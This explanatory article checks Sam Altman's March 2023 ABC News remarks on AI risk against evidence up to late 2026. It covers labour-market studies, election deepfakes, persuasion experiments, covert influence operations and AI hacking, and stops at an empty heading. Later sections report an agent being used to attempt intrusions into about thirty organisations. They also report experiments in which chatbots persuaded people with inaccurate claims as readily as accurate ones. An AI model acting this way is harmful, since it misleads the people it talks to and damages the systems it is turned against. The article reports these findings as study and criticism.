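# Sam Altman's March 2023 ABC News interview on AI risks, and how its expectations held up

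## What Altman said in the interview and how to test it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In March 2023 he gave a long interview to Rebecca Jarvis, chief business, technology and economics correspondent of the American network ABC News. They discussed the good and harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Altman still runs OpenAI, and *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reports that he spoke publicly about the pace of AI at the start of December 2026.

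The occasion for the interview was the release of GPT-4. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public in late November 2022, and it released GPT-4, a more capable language model, on 14 March 2023. A language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict the next word, and it builds its answers that way. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers, according to the network's write-up for Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). As Mollman (2023) recounted that week in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers*, OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit in 2015 and became a "capped-profit" business in 2019, with Microsoft as a major investor. Altman was therefore warning about a technology he was also selling, which is a reason to read both his fears and his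 promises with some care.

ABC's photographs of the interview are dated 15 March. ABC published the article and aired the television broadcast on 16 March, then released a video of just over 21 minutes, *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (ABC News, 2023), on 17 March. Jarvis also interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

The article and the video each include remarks that the other lacks. *AI Transcript (WEBVTT)*, a time-stamped machine transcript on a Brigham Young University site, gives the video's wording but has no speaker labels. The answers from about 2:46 to 7:03 seem to be Murati's, because Jarvis opens that stretch by turning to "one of the people who built this technology" and asking about safety again. It would be unsafe to attribute anything in that stretch to Altman, including the remark that machines will at some point do much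 of the cognitive work that humans do.

### The line about being scared

Early in the interview, Jarvis said that the unknowns were exhilarating and terrifying at once. Altman answered that OpenAI had to be careful, that it could not do all of this in a laboratory, and that "people should be happy that we are a little bit scared of this", which became the interview's best-known line. By "we" he meant the people building the technology. When Jarvis asked whether that included him, he said that of course he was a little scared, and that if he claimed otherwise people should "either not trust me or be very unhappy I'm in this job". TheBlaze's *CEO behind ChatGPT admits he's 'a little bit scared'* reports the same exchange and names both speakers.

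People commonly misread Altman's remark as being about the public's fear rather than the developers'. The Washington Examiner's *Good for public to be ‘little scared’ of ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO says* opens by saying Altman is happy that people are hesitant about the chatbot, though it quotes him correctly two paragraphs later. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) quotes him correctly but places the remark in a Senate committee hearing. Altman did speak to senators that year, but in May, two months after he made the remark to Jarvis.

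Altman was giving an opinion about the right temperament for people in his job, and no later event can show that to be right or wrong. Advice to the public to be afraid would have been closer to a forecast, because it would imply that they were in danger.

### Jobs, misuse and control

Altman said that AI "is going to eliminate a lot of current jobs, that's true", and that "We can make much better ones". *Tech guru behind ChatGPT 'a little bit scared' of his creation* (Clark, 2023) also attributes these words to him. He said that earlier technological revolutions had changed many jobs and ended some, and that people had found new things to do, though he admitted that he did not know what the new jobs would be this time. Humanity had shown that it could adapt to major shifts "over a couple of generations", he said, but if some of these shifts came in "a single-digit number of years", that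 was "the part I worry about the most". The long video omits the half about generations, so the comparison is missing there.

When Jarvis asked for the worst possible outcome, Altman said there was a set of them and named two. The models "could be used for large-scale disinformation", meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive. They could also be used for "offensive cyberattacks" now that they were getting better at writing computer code. Separately, Altman said the thing he most cautioned users about was hallucination, when a model presents a false statement as fact without anyone intending to deceive.

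Altman made no prediction about the 2024 American election. "We don't know, is the honest answer," he said, according to the transcript, and he assured the interviewer that OpenAI was monitoring closely and could turn things off. NBC Boston also reported that the company was thinking about the election.

He was more certain about his competitors, saying that OpenAI would not be the only creator of this technology and that there would be "other people who don't put some of the safety limits" on it that OpenAI did. He said society had "a limited amount of time" to work out how to react and regulate. He also worried about authoritarian governments building such systems, and called Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world "chilling".

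Altman did not share the science-fiction fear of machines that make their own plans. "It waits for someone to give it an input," he said of the model, which he described as "very much in human control". In the video he adds that any engineer at OpenAI could disable it. Jarvis later asked whether such systems could communicate with each other and plan humanity's destruction. The answer was that they could not, but that other kinds of AI "that are not a large language model" might "in the far future". The speaker is probably Altman, since the question comes shortly after several about his dealings with Elon Musk.

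Altman described the models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database", or at least said that this was what OpenAI wanted them to become. He said the company was releasing them early so that it could make its mistakes "while the stakes are low". Working in secret up to some future "GPT-7" and then releasing it all at once, he said, had "a lot more downside".

The video also has an exchange about a series of imagined buttons, the last of which would stop AI altogether if there were a 5% chance that it would end the world. The speaker replies, "I would push a button to slow it down," and adds that "we will need to figure out ways to slow down this technology over time". The exchange directly follows the remark about better jobs, so the reply is almost certainly Altman's. He did not repeat to Jarvis his starkest remark of that winter, that a bad outcome would be "lights-out for all of us",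 which Bove (2023) had reported in January in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future*.

Altman contrasted these risks with the benefits. He said everyone could have "an incredible educator in our pocket" and medical advice "beyond what we can get today", and every profession could have the kind of "co-pilot" that programmers already had. According to BYU's *AI Transcript (Condensed)*, a second version of the machine transcript, he said children then starting school would be "smarter and more capable than we can imagine" by the time they finished.

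### Forecasts, worries, descriptions and hopes

These remarks are not all the same sort of thing, and a fair test depends on which sort each one is.

Some of Altman's statements in the interview are forecasts, which events can show to be right or wrong. He said flatly that AI would eliminate a lot of jobs and that less careful developers would appear. His claims about the need to slow the technology down and the limited time for society to respond are also forecasts, although he never said how long that time was.

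Others are conditional worries, in which Altman said that something would be bad if it happened but did not predict that it would. His statements about disinformation, cyberattacks and the rush of job changes all contain a "could" or an "if". If no wave of disinformation had come, he would not have been wrong to say that models could produce one. It is more useful to ask whether the things he feared happened, and on what scale.

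Altman's remark that GPT-4 waits for an input was a fair description of a chatbot in March 2023. But he offered it as a reason not to fear loss of control, and that reason holds only while the description is accurate. The test is whether it still fits the systems of 2026. His "reasoning engine" remark is partly a description and partly an aim.

Altman expressed hopes about tutors, medical advice and better jobs. He mostly described them using "can", so he committed himself to very little.

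Altman gave no probabilities and almost no dates, and these omissions matter nearly as much to a forecaster's record as what he said. The only percentage in the conversation, the 5% chance of the end of the world, came from the hypothetical question, and he answered without saying whether he thought the figure was too high or too low. When Jarvis asked him to describe the world in one, five and ten years, he replied that society's creativity would decide what people did with AI. Only two remarks include a time frame. One is the "single-digit number of years". The other is the promise about schoolchildren, who will leave high school around 2035 or 2036, but that date is of little use because nobody can measure "smarter than we can imagine".

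Forecasts also differ in how hard they were to make. It was already clear that OpenAI would have competitors. NBC Boston noted in its report of the interview that Google had unveiled a chatbot named Bard and the Chinese company Baidu had shown one named Ernie, so Altman deserves little credit for predicting competition. It was less clear whether competitors would drop the safety limits.

### From a remark to a test

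Testing Altman's worry about job shifts within a single-digit number of years first requires a deadline. Nine full years from March 2023 end in March 2032. On the most generous reading, anything short of ten years counts, so the window closes in March 2033. By December 2026, a little over a third of that longer window has passed.

The evidence of 2026 can therefore confirm Altman's worry about the speed of job losses but cannot yet refute it. If AI had already eliminated large numbers of jobs, his worry would be confirmed regardless of what happened later. If it has not, the worry is still open, because more than six years remain. Schwartz (2026) reported in *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* that Altman later admitted he had been wrong about jobs, but his admission does not settle the question before those years have passed.

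A reasonable measure of a shift is employment in AI-exposed occupations, meaning jobs in which current AI systems can do or help with many of the tasks. If employment in those jobs falls well behind employment in other jobs, and the ordinary business cycle does not explain the gap, that is a shift of the kind Altman had in mind. A handful of layoffs would not count, since he was comparing these shifts with ones that had taken generations. Company announcements that blame AI for job cuts are weaker evidence than employment data, because a company chooses which reason to give.

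The other claims need similar decisions about scale. One fake video would satisfy the words "could be used", so a serious test of the disinformation worry requires evidence of campaigns that reached many people, and preferably signs that they changed what people believed or did. For cyberattacks, the question is similarly how much AI added to what attackers could do before. The claim about human control should be tested on agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Open-weight models are an important case for the claim about less careful developers, because their trained parameters are published and anyone can run them and remove their safeguards.

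The release policy is hard to test because half of it is a comparison with a world in which OpenAI kept everything secret until GPT-7, which nobody can observe. The other half can be checked by looking at whether OpenAI found serious problems while they were still easy to fix.

Each claim can end with one of four verdicts:

- **Borne out**: by December 2026 the thing Altman described has happened, on roughly the scale his words suggest. For a description of GPT-4, it still fits current systems.
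- **Partly borne out**: a distinct part of the claim has come true, or the whole of it on a clearly smaller scale.
- **Not borne out so far**: evidence could have shown it by now and does not. "So far" is there because most of the claims have no deadline.
- **Too vague to judge**: a believer and a sceptic could look at the same facts and each go away satisfied.

A worry counts as "borne out" if the feared thing happened, whether or not Altman predicted it. A worry that is "not borne out so far" may still have been reasonable.

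| Claim | Kind | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates "a lot of current jobs" | Forecast | Large, lasting job losses with AI as the main cause | Steady employment in AI-exposed occupations despite wide use of AI |
| Job shifts come in "a single-digit number of years" | Conditional worry | A steep fall in AI-exposed occupations before March 2033 | Only slow change by March 2033 |
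| "Much better" jobs replace the old ones | Hope | New kinds of work with higher pay or satisfaction for the people displaced | Displaced workers in worse jobs or none |
| Large-scale disinformation | Conditional worry | AI-made campaigns with wide reach and a measurable effect | Little use, or wide use with no detectable effect |
| Offensive cyberattacks | Conditional worry | Attacks that AI made more frequent, cheaper or more damaging | Attackers gaining little from AI |
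| Other developers omit OpenAI's safety limits | Forecast | Capable models with weak or removable safeguards in wide use | Similar safeguards across all capable models |
| Society has "a limited amount of time" to respond | Forecast | Serious harm arriving before working rules | Working rules in place ahead of serious harm |
| The model "waits for someone to give it an input" | Description | People still starting and directing each step | Agents acting at length, or against instructions, without prompting |
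| "A reasoning engine, not a fact database" | Description and aim | Models solving new problems that they cannot have memorised | Success only on familiar problems |
| Early release finds problems "while the stakes are low" | Forecast | OpenAI fixing serious faults before they do much harm | Serious harm from released models before any fix |
| AI will need ways to slow it down | Forecast | Harm or danger that a slower pace would have reduced, and attempts to slow down | Fast progress that institutions absorb without trouble |
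| Tutors and medical advice for everyone | Hope | Wide access, with better learning and health in careful trials | Narrow access, or wide access with no benefit |

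## Whether AI displaced jobs as fast as Altman feared

Altman forecast that AI would eliminate many jobs, and he worried most that this might happen in less than ten years. Researchers have more data on this than on most of what he told Jarvis, though nearly all of it is American. National totals are reliable, but a change limited to a small group barely affects them. Studies of particular occupations and companies come closer to isolating AI's effect, but they depend more on the researchers' assumptions.

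### Employment in the whole economy

In November 2026, American unemployment was 4.0%, and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell slightly because about 178,000 people left the labour force, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one, but Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak".

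The unemployment rate rules out the worst case. It has been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so it was already low before ChatGPT existed. If AI had put many millions of people out of work for good, the rate would almost certainly be higher.

The payroll loss is harder to interpret. The CBS News report *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, and a shrinking labour force would also weaken hiring. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas told the New York Times that the economy was settling into slow job growth, with rising productivity increasingly making up for it. AI could be contributing to that, but a monthly total cannot separate its effect from the other causes.

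### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of job turnover gives a total to compare this with. Employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to Carter's *Job Market* (2026), and 1.6 million the month before, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). The layoffs blamed on AI therefore come to about 0.3% of the total. The October layoff rate was 1% of employment, near its historic low, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

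Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was something like earlier over-hiring. At a summit in India a month later, Altman said that there was "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and also some real displacement, according to Fortune (2026). He did not know how much there was of each.

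The count can also be too low, because companies that freeze hiring or do not replace people who leave make no layoff announcement. Goldman's economists tried to account for this with a model, and as of June 2026 they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs, but small next to 1.567 million.

The monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, are a further reason for caution. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the firm records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the causes. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. In November the figure rose to 20,992, as CFi.CN reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's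 usefulness did not change that much from month to month, so these swings probably come from the timing of a few large announcements. Some announcements also cover job cuts that will happen years later. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

### AI-exposed occupations against the rest

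The best-known comparison of occupations is a Stanford University paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (revised 2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It grouped occupations by their exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age. It found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

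The 19% figure is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment rises from 100 to 110 in the less exposed occupations and falls from 100 to 89 in the exposed ones, the exposed group is 19% behind but has lost only 11% of its jobs. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the gap was 16%, but young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. Employment of older workers grew by 6% to 9% over the same period.

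The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and dismissals played a smaller part. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help one. The three economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

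Economists at the regional Federal Reserve banks have also found that the problem is getting hired. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November commentary from the Cleveland Fed, Kaymak (2026) tracked workers as they moved in and out of unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were losing jobs no faster than before but were taking longer to find new ones.

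In research for the Richmond Fed, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso also found that the chance of finding a job had fallen further for people in highly exposed occupations. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the decline since mid-2023, and concluded that AI exposure was "an important but not dominant factor". Something else must also have been slowing hiring, since the decline affected so many people in jobs where AI can do little of the work.

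The Dallas Fed published a slightly different account in January 2026. Its researchers agreed that layoffs were not the cause, but traced lower youth employment in exposed occupations mainly to fewer people going straight into work from outside the labour force, as many school and college leavers do. Changes in how many unemployed people found jobs mattered less.

Two other research groups looked for harm to employment and did not find it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older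 graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no spike in unemployment and no significant rise relative to either group. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching did not change the result.

In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI. Researchers on the lab's first study of the question wrote in an article for the think tank Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a smaller share of people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They had found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

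### Job advertisements and AI agents

Most of this evidence covers years when people used AI mainly as a chatbot. Agents, which need less prompting, might replace more work. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data on AI use from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models, and 34.8 million job advertisements from American listed companies.

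They could not observe how much each company used agents, so they inferred its exposure from its share price. For each company they estimated this equation over 26 weeks:

*company's return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return + error*

Both returns are weekly and measured above the risk-free interest rate. Growth in agent use is the weekly growth, across all of OpenRouter, in text that models process when they call outside software, for example to run code or search a database. The coefficient β measures how strongly the company's shares move with that growth after accounting for the overall market. Investors seem to expect agents to affect companies with a high β.

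Companies with a higher β went on to advertise fewer jobs. For each standard deviation of β, a typical-sized difference between companies, growth in advertisements was 2.11% lower over six months and 3.20% lower over nine. Borri and colleagues then looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on 29 September 2025. High-β and low-β companies had shown no significant difference before the release, but over the next six months growth in advertisements was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of β. Only non-senior jobs showed a significant fall, which fits the Stanford findings on young workers.

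The before-and-after comparison is the best part of this evidence, because a slow decline that began years earlier would also have shown up before the release. But β measures what investors believed, and investors can be wrong or reacting to something else about a company. The results also show only that some companies advertised fewer jobs than others, not how many jobs were lost across the economy. Irwin reported that total job openings rose in October 2026, with large increases in finance and professional services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI.

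The share of junior workers can fall without their number falling. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. At the foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, the junior share of staff fell, mainly because the branches hired more senior people. Total employment at these branches may have grown slightly.

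### Why careful studies disagree

All three results could be correct, because some of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team measured. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupations in the Stanford data, but Fairlie and Wu count the same person as employed. The occupational mix, which Yale measured, would barely change if companies hired fewer junior programmers and more senior ones.

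The data also differ. ADP's records are very large but cover only companies that use its services. The Current Population Survey represents the whole country, but it reaches few people of any one age in any one occupation, so a modest change is hard to tell from chance. Comparing recent graduates with older ones will also understate the damage if AI makes life harder for older graduates too.

The hardest question is how much of the fall in employment was due to interest rates rather than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and higher borrowing costs tend to slow hiring. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that spring, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Employment could have fallen later simply because companies did not replace people who left. On this view, researchers who measure AI's effect from November 2022 are blaming it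 for a slowdown that had already begun.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers remains when they control for exposure to interest-rate increases, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap has also widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. A shock in 2022 explains the initial hiring slowdown better than it explains a gap that was still growing in June 2026. Most likely, interest rates started much of the slowdown and AI has since added to it for early-career workers, though nobody has measured well how much each contributed.

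### Altman's own assessment

At a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference on 26 May 2026, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). One reason he gave for the difference was that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his messages for a time, then went back to answering some himself.

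He gave another reason in a podcast, which Windows Central covered in August in *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* (2026). He said that after GPT-4 he had expected much more disruption "very quickly", with the software business "up for grabs right away". But he found that "the economy just has so much inertia", with people still buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

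These admissions make Altman's record look worse than the 2023 transcript does. He told Jarvis that rapid job loss would worry him if it happened, but he later said he had expected a good deal of it soon, and that expectation proved wrong.

In his May talk, Altman also brought up the charge that he could have spared the world a lot of "fear mongering". He replied that at the time he had thought "I see this is a real risk we should probably talk about it", and that the risk might still come true. This is a fair defence of what he said to Jarvis, but a weaker defence of his expectation that the harm would come soon.

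OpenAI's planned stock market listing is a reason for some caution about Altman's change of tone. When he spoke in May, the company was preparing to file for a listing that could value it at $1 trillion, Reuters reported. A company about to sell shares to the public has an interest in seeming less threatening to voters and regulators, but also in telling investors that its products can do the work of expensive employees. Altman's conclusion is consistent with most of the labour data, which is a better reason to accept it than his word.

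### New jobs

Altman hoped that "much better" jobs would make up for these losses. The clearest new jobs so far are in building data centres. Goldman's economists estimated that construction employment tied to them was 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that this work ends when the building is finished. There is little sign that it goes to the graphic designers and customer service staff whose jobs Goldman sees AI reducing. Lichtenberg also reports Goldman's finding that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest.

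### Verdicts on extent and speed

Altman's forecast that AI would eliminate a lot of jobs was **partly right**. Companies have cut some jobs because of AI and have probably left a larger number of junior positions unfilled. Both effects are clearly smaller than "a lot of current jobs" suggests, and most experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have kept their jobs.

Altman's worry about speed has not been borne out so far, because there has been no steep fall in jobs across AI-exposed occupations, though one could still come before the window closes in March 2033. The low layoff figures may also understate the risk, because the economy has not yet been through a recession with capable agents available. Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that the bank thinks AI could eventually displace that share of workers, and that Goldman's Briggs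 found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do the same with AI, much of the job loss could come within a year or two.

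## Whether AI was used for disinformation and cyberattacks

Altman's warnings about disinformation, cyberattacks and less careful developers all concern deliberate harm done with AI. Testing each warning involves asking whether the misuse happened, how much of it there was, and how much harm it added to what people were already causing without AI.

Proof that someone misused AI does not by itself show that AI made things worse. A cloned voice or an attacker's chat logs can show that AI was involved, but not what the person who used it would have done otherwise. In January 2024, for example, an automated phone call in an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. The street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reported. But a voice impersonator could have recorded much the same message,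 and it is unclear whether the call stopped anyone from voting.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked for this kind of added harm in all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

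In 39 of the cases, they found no intent to deceive. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned version of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found "cheap fakes", made with older methods such as slowing down or misleadingly cutting video, seven times as often as AI-made content.

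Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the cost of making false content had never been the main limit on disinformation. The hard part is getting people to see and believe it. Most people who accept a false political story already agree with its message, so additional stories mostly compete for the same audience. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false narratives of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and hurricane relief.

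The count comes from a database of known cases, so it misses any that nobody noticed, and AI-written text is much harder to notice than a fake video. A few hundred dollars saved on each fake also adds up to a large saving across ten thousand. Some effects have little to do with false beliefs. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, said they had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus".

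### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

Most of these ads did not tell viewers about the AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The group followed news reports, watched for AI visuals and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The true share without a disclosure is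 probably higher, because searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones. The group also calls its total an undercount.

Whether an ad discloses its use of AI is a poor measure of its honesty. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage of things like a handshake, which misleads nobody about anything important, even without a label. But an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender, which would have been made up even if the ad had been labelled. Talarico said his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

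*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. But Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still be influenced by its false claims.

The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the ads, so it is a better measure of their reach than of what AI added. Without AI, campaigns would probably have spent much of this money on other ads. PolitiFact reported that earlier in the campaign, a set of AI ads about Talarico from the group Citizens for Sanity got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. An impression means only that an ad appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several.

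### How far chatbots shift political views

A chatbot, unlike a fake video, can answer a person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion through conversation, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

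Elite competitive debaters, who could choose and research the issues in advance, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among participants who replied to a follow-up had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

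The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

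However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports earlier experiments with 76,977 people, found that telling one model to use made-up information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The danger is that false claims weaken a persuader's case so little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, even when nobody had asked them to deceive.

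Much of this may not carry over to an election. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Few voters will choose to spend that long arguing with a political chatbot. In an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than an ordinary campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. A campaign can also show such a video to millions of people who did not ask to see it.

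### Covert campaigns

Covert influence operations, in which a government or other group hides who is behind a message, fit Altman's warning better than open advertising does. OpenAI publishes reports on the operations it catches that use its models. It grades their reach on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

Many of these operations reached almost nobody. OpenAI put one in Category One, the lowest, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no engagement. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI judged that in one case the posting accounts' popularity affected engagement more than the use of AI content did.

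The latest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

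The Russian operation's reach is easily mistaken for a result of its use of AI. The operators ran a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research rather than AI text. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny reported that they mainly used it to write internal reports to a superior. ChatGPT may have made the operation cheaper to run, but the hired staff and false identities probably did more to make it convincing.

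### Was the fear of disinformation overdone?

The record since 2024 mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. AI content has become common, but the operations that spread furthest still depended on paid advertising, popular accounts or people on the ground. Similar fears arose in 2019, when OpenAI announced its GPT-2 model but held back the most capable version, partly because people might use it to produce misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the feared wave of misinformation did not come.

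However, the effects people fear most are very hard to measure. Voters see hundreds of messages from many sources, and campaigns aim their ads at chosen groups rather than random ones, so researchers cannot simply compare people who saw an ad with people who did not. A shift of one percentage point can decide a close race but be too small for a poll to detect. Some of the damage may come from distrust rather than false beliefs. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may give up and decide "I'm not going to believe anything". Politicians can also dismiss real recordings as fakes, a danger that Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge but left out of their count.

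Because the effects of AI disinformation are hard to measure, the lack of proven effects is only weak evidence that it is harmless. But this difficulty doesn't support claims that AI has swung an election, and the burden of proof is on the people who make them.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In 2023, GPT-4 was of limited use to hackers. OpenAI had outside security experts test it before release and published the results in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). The model could explain some flaws in short pieces of code and help draft deceptive emails, but it was poor at turning a flaw into a working attack. Altman's warning to Jarvis was therefore about what later models might be able to do.

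Attackers did start using AI models. In an October report, OpenAI (2025) said that the hacking groups using its models followed well-known patterns. A month later, Anthropic reported a more serious case. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The agent did most of the work itself, but the group succeeded in only a small number of cases.

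In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Outside assessments matter because an AI company can benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

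The model was seven months ahead of trend, so one this good at exploiting flaws would have been expected around November 2026 anyway. The restriction gave defenders a little time. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### Attacks in 2026

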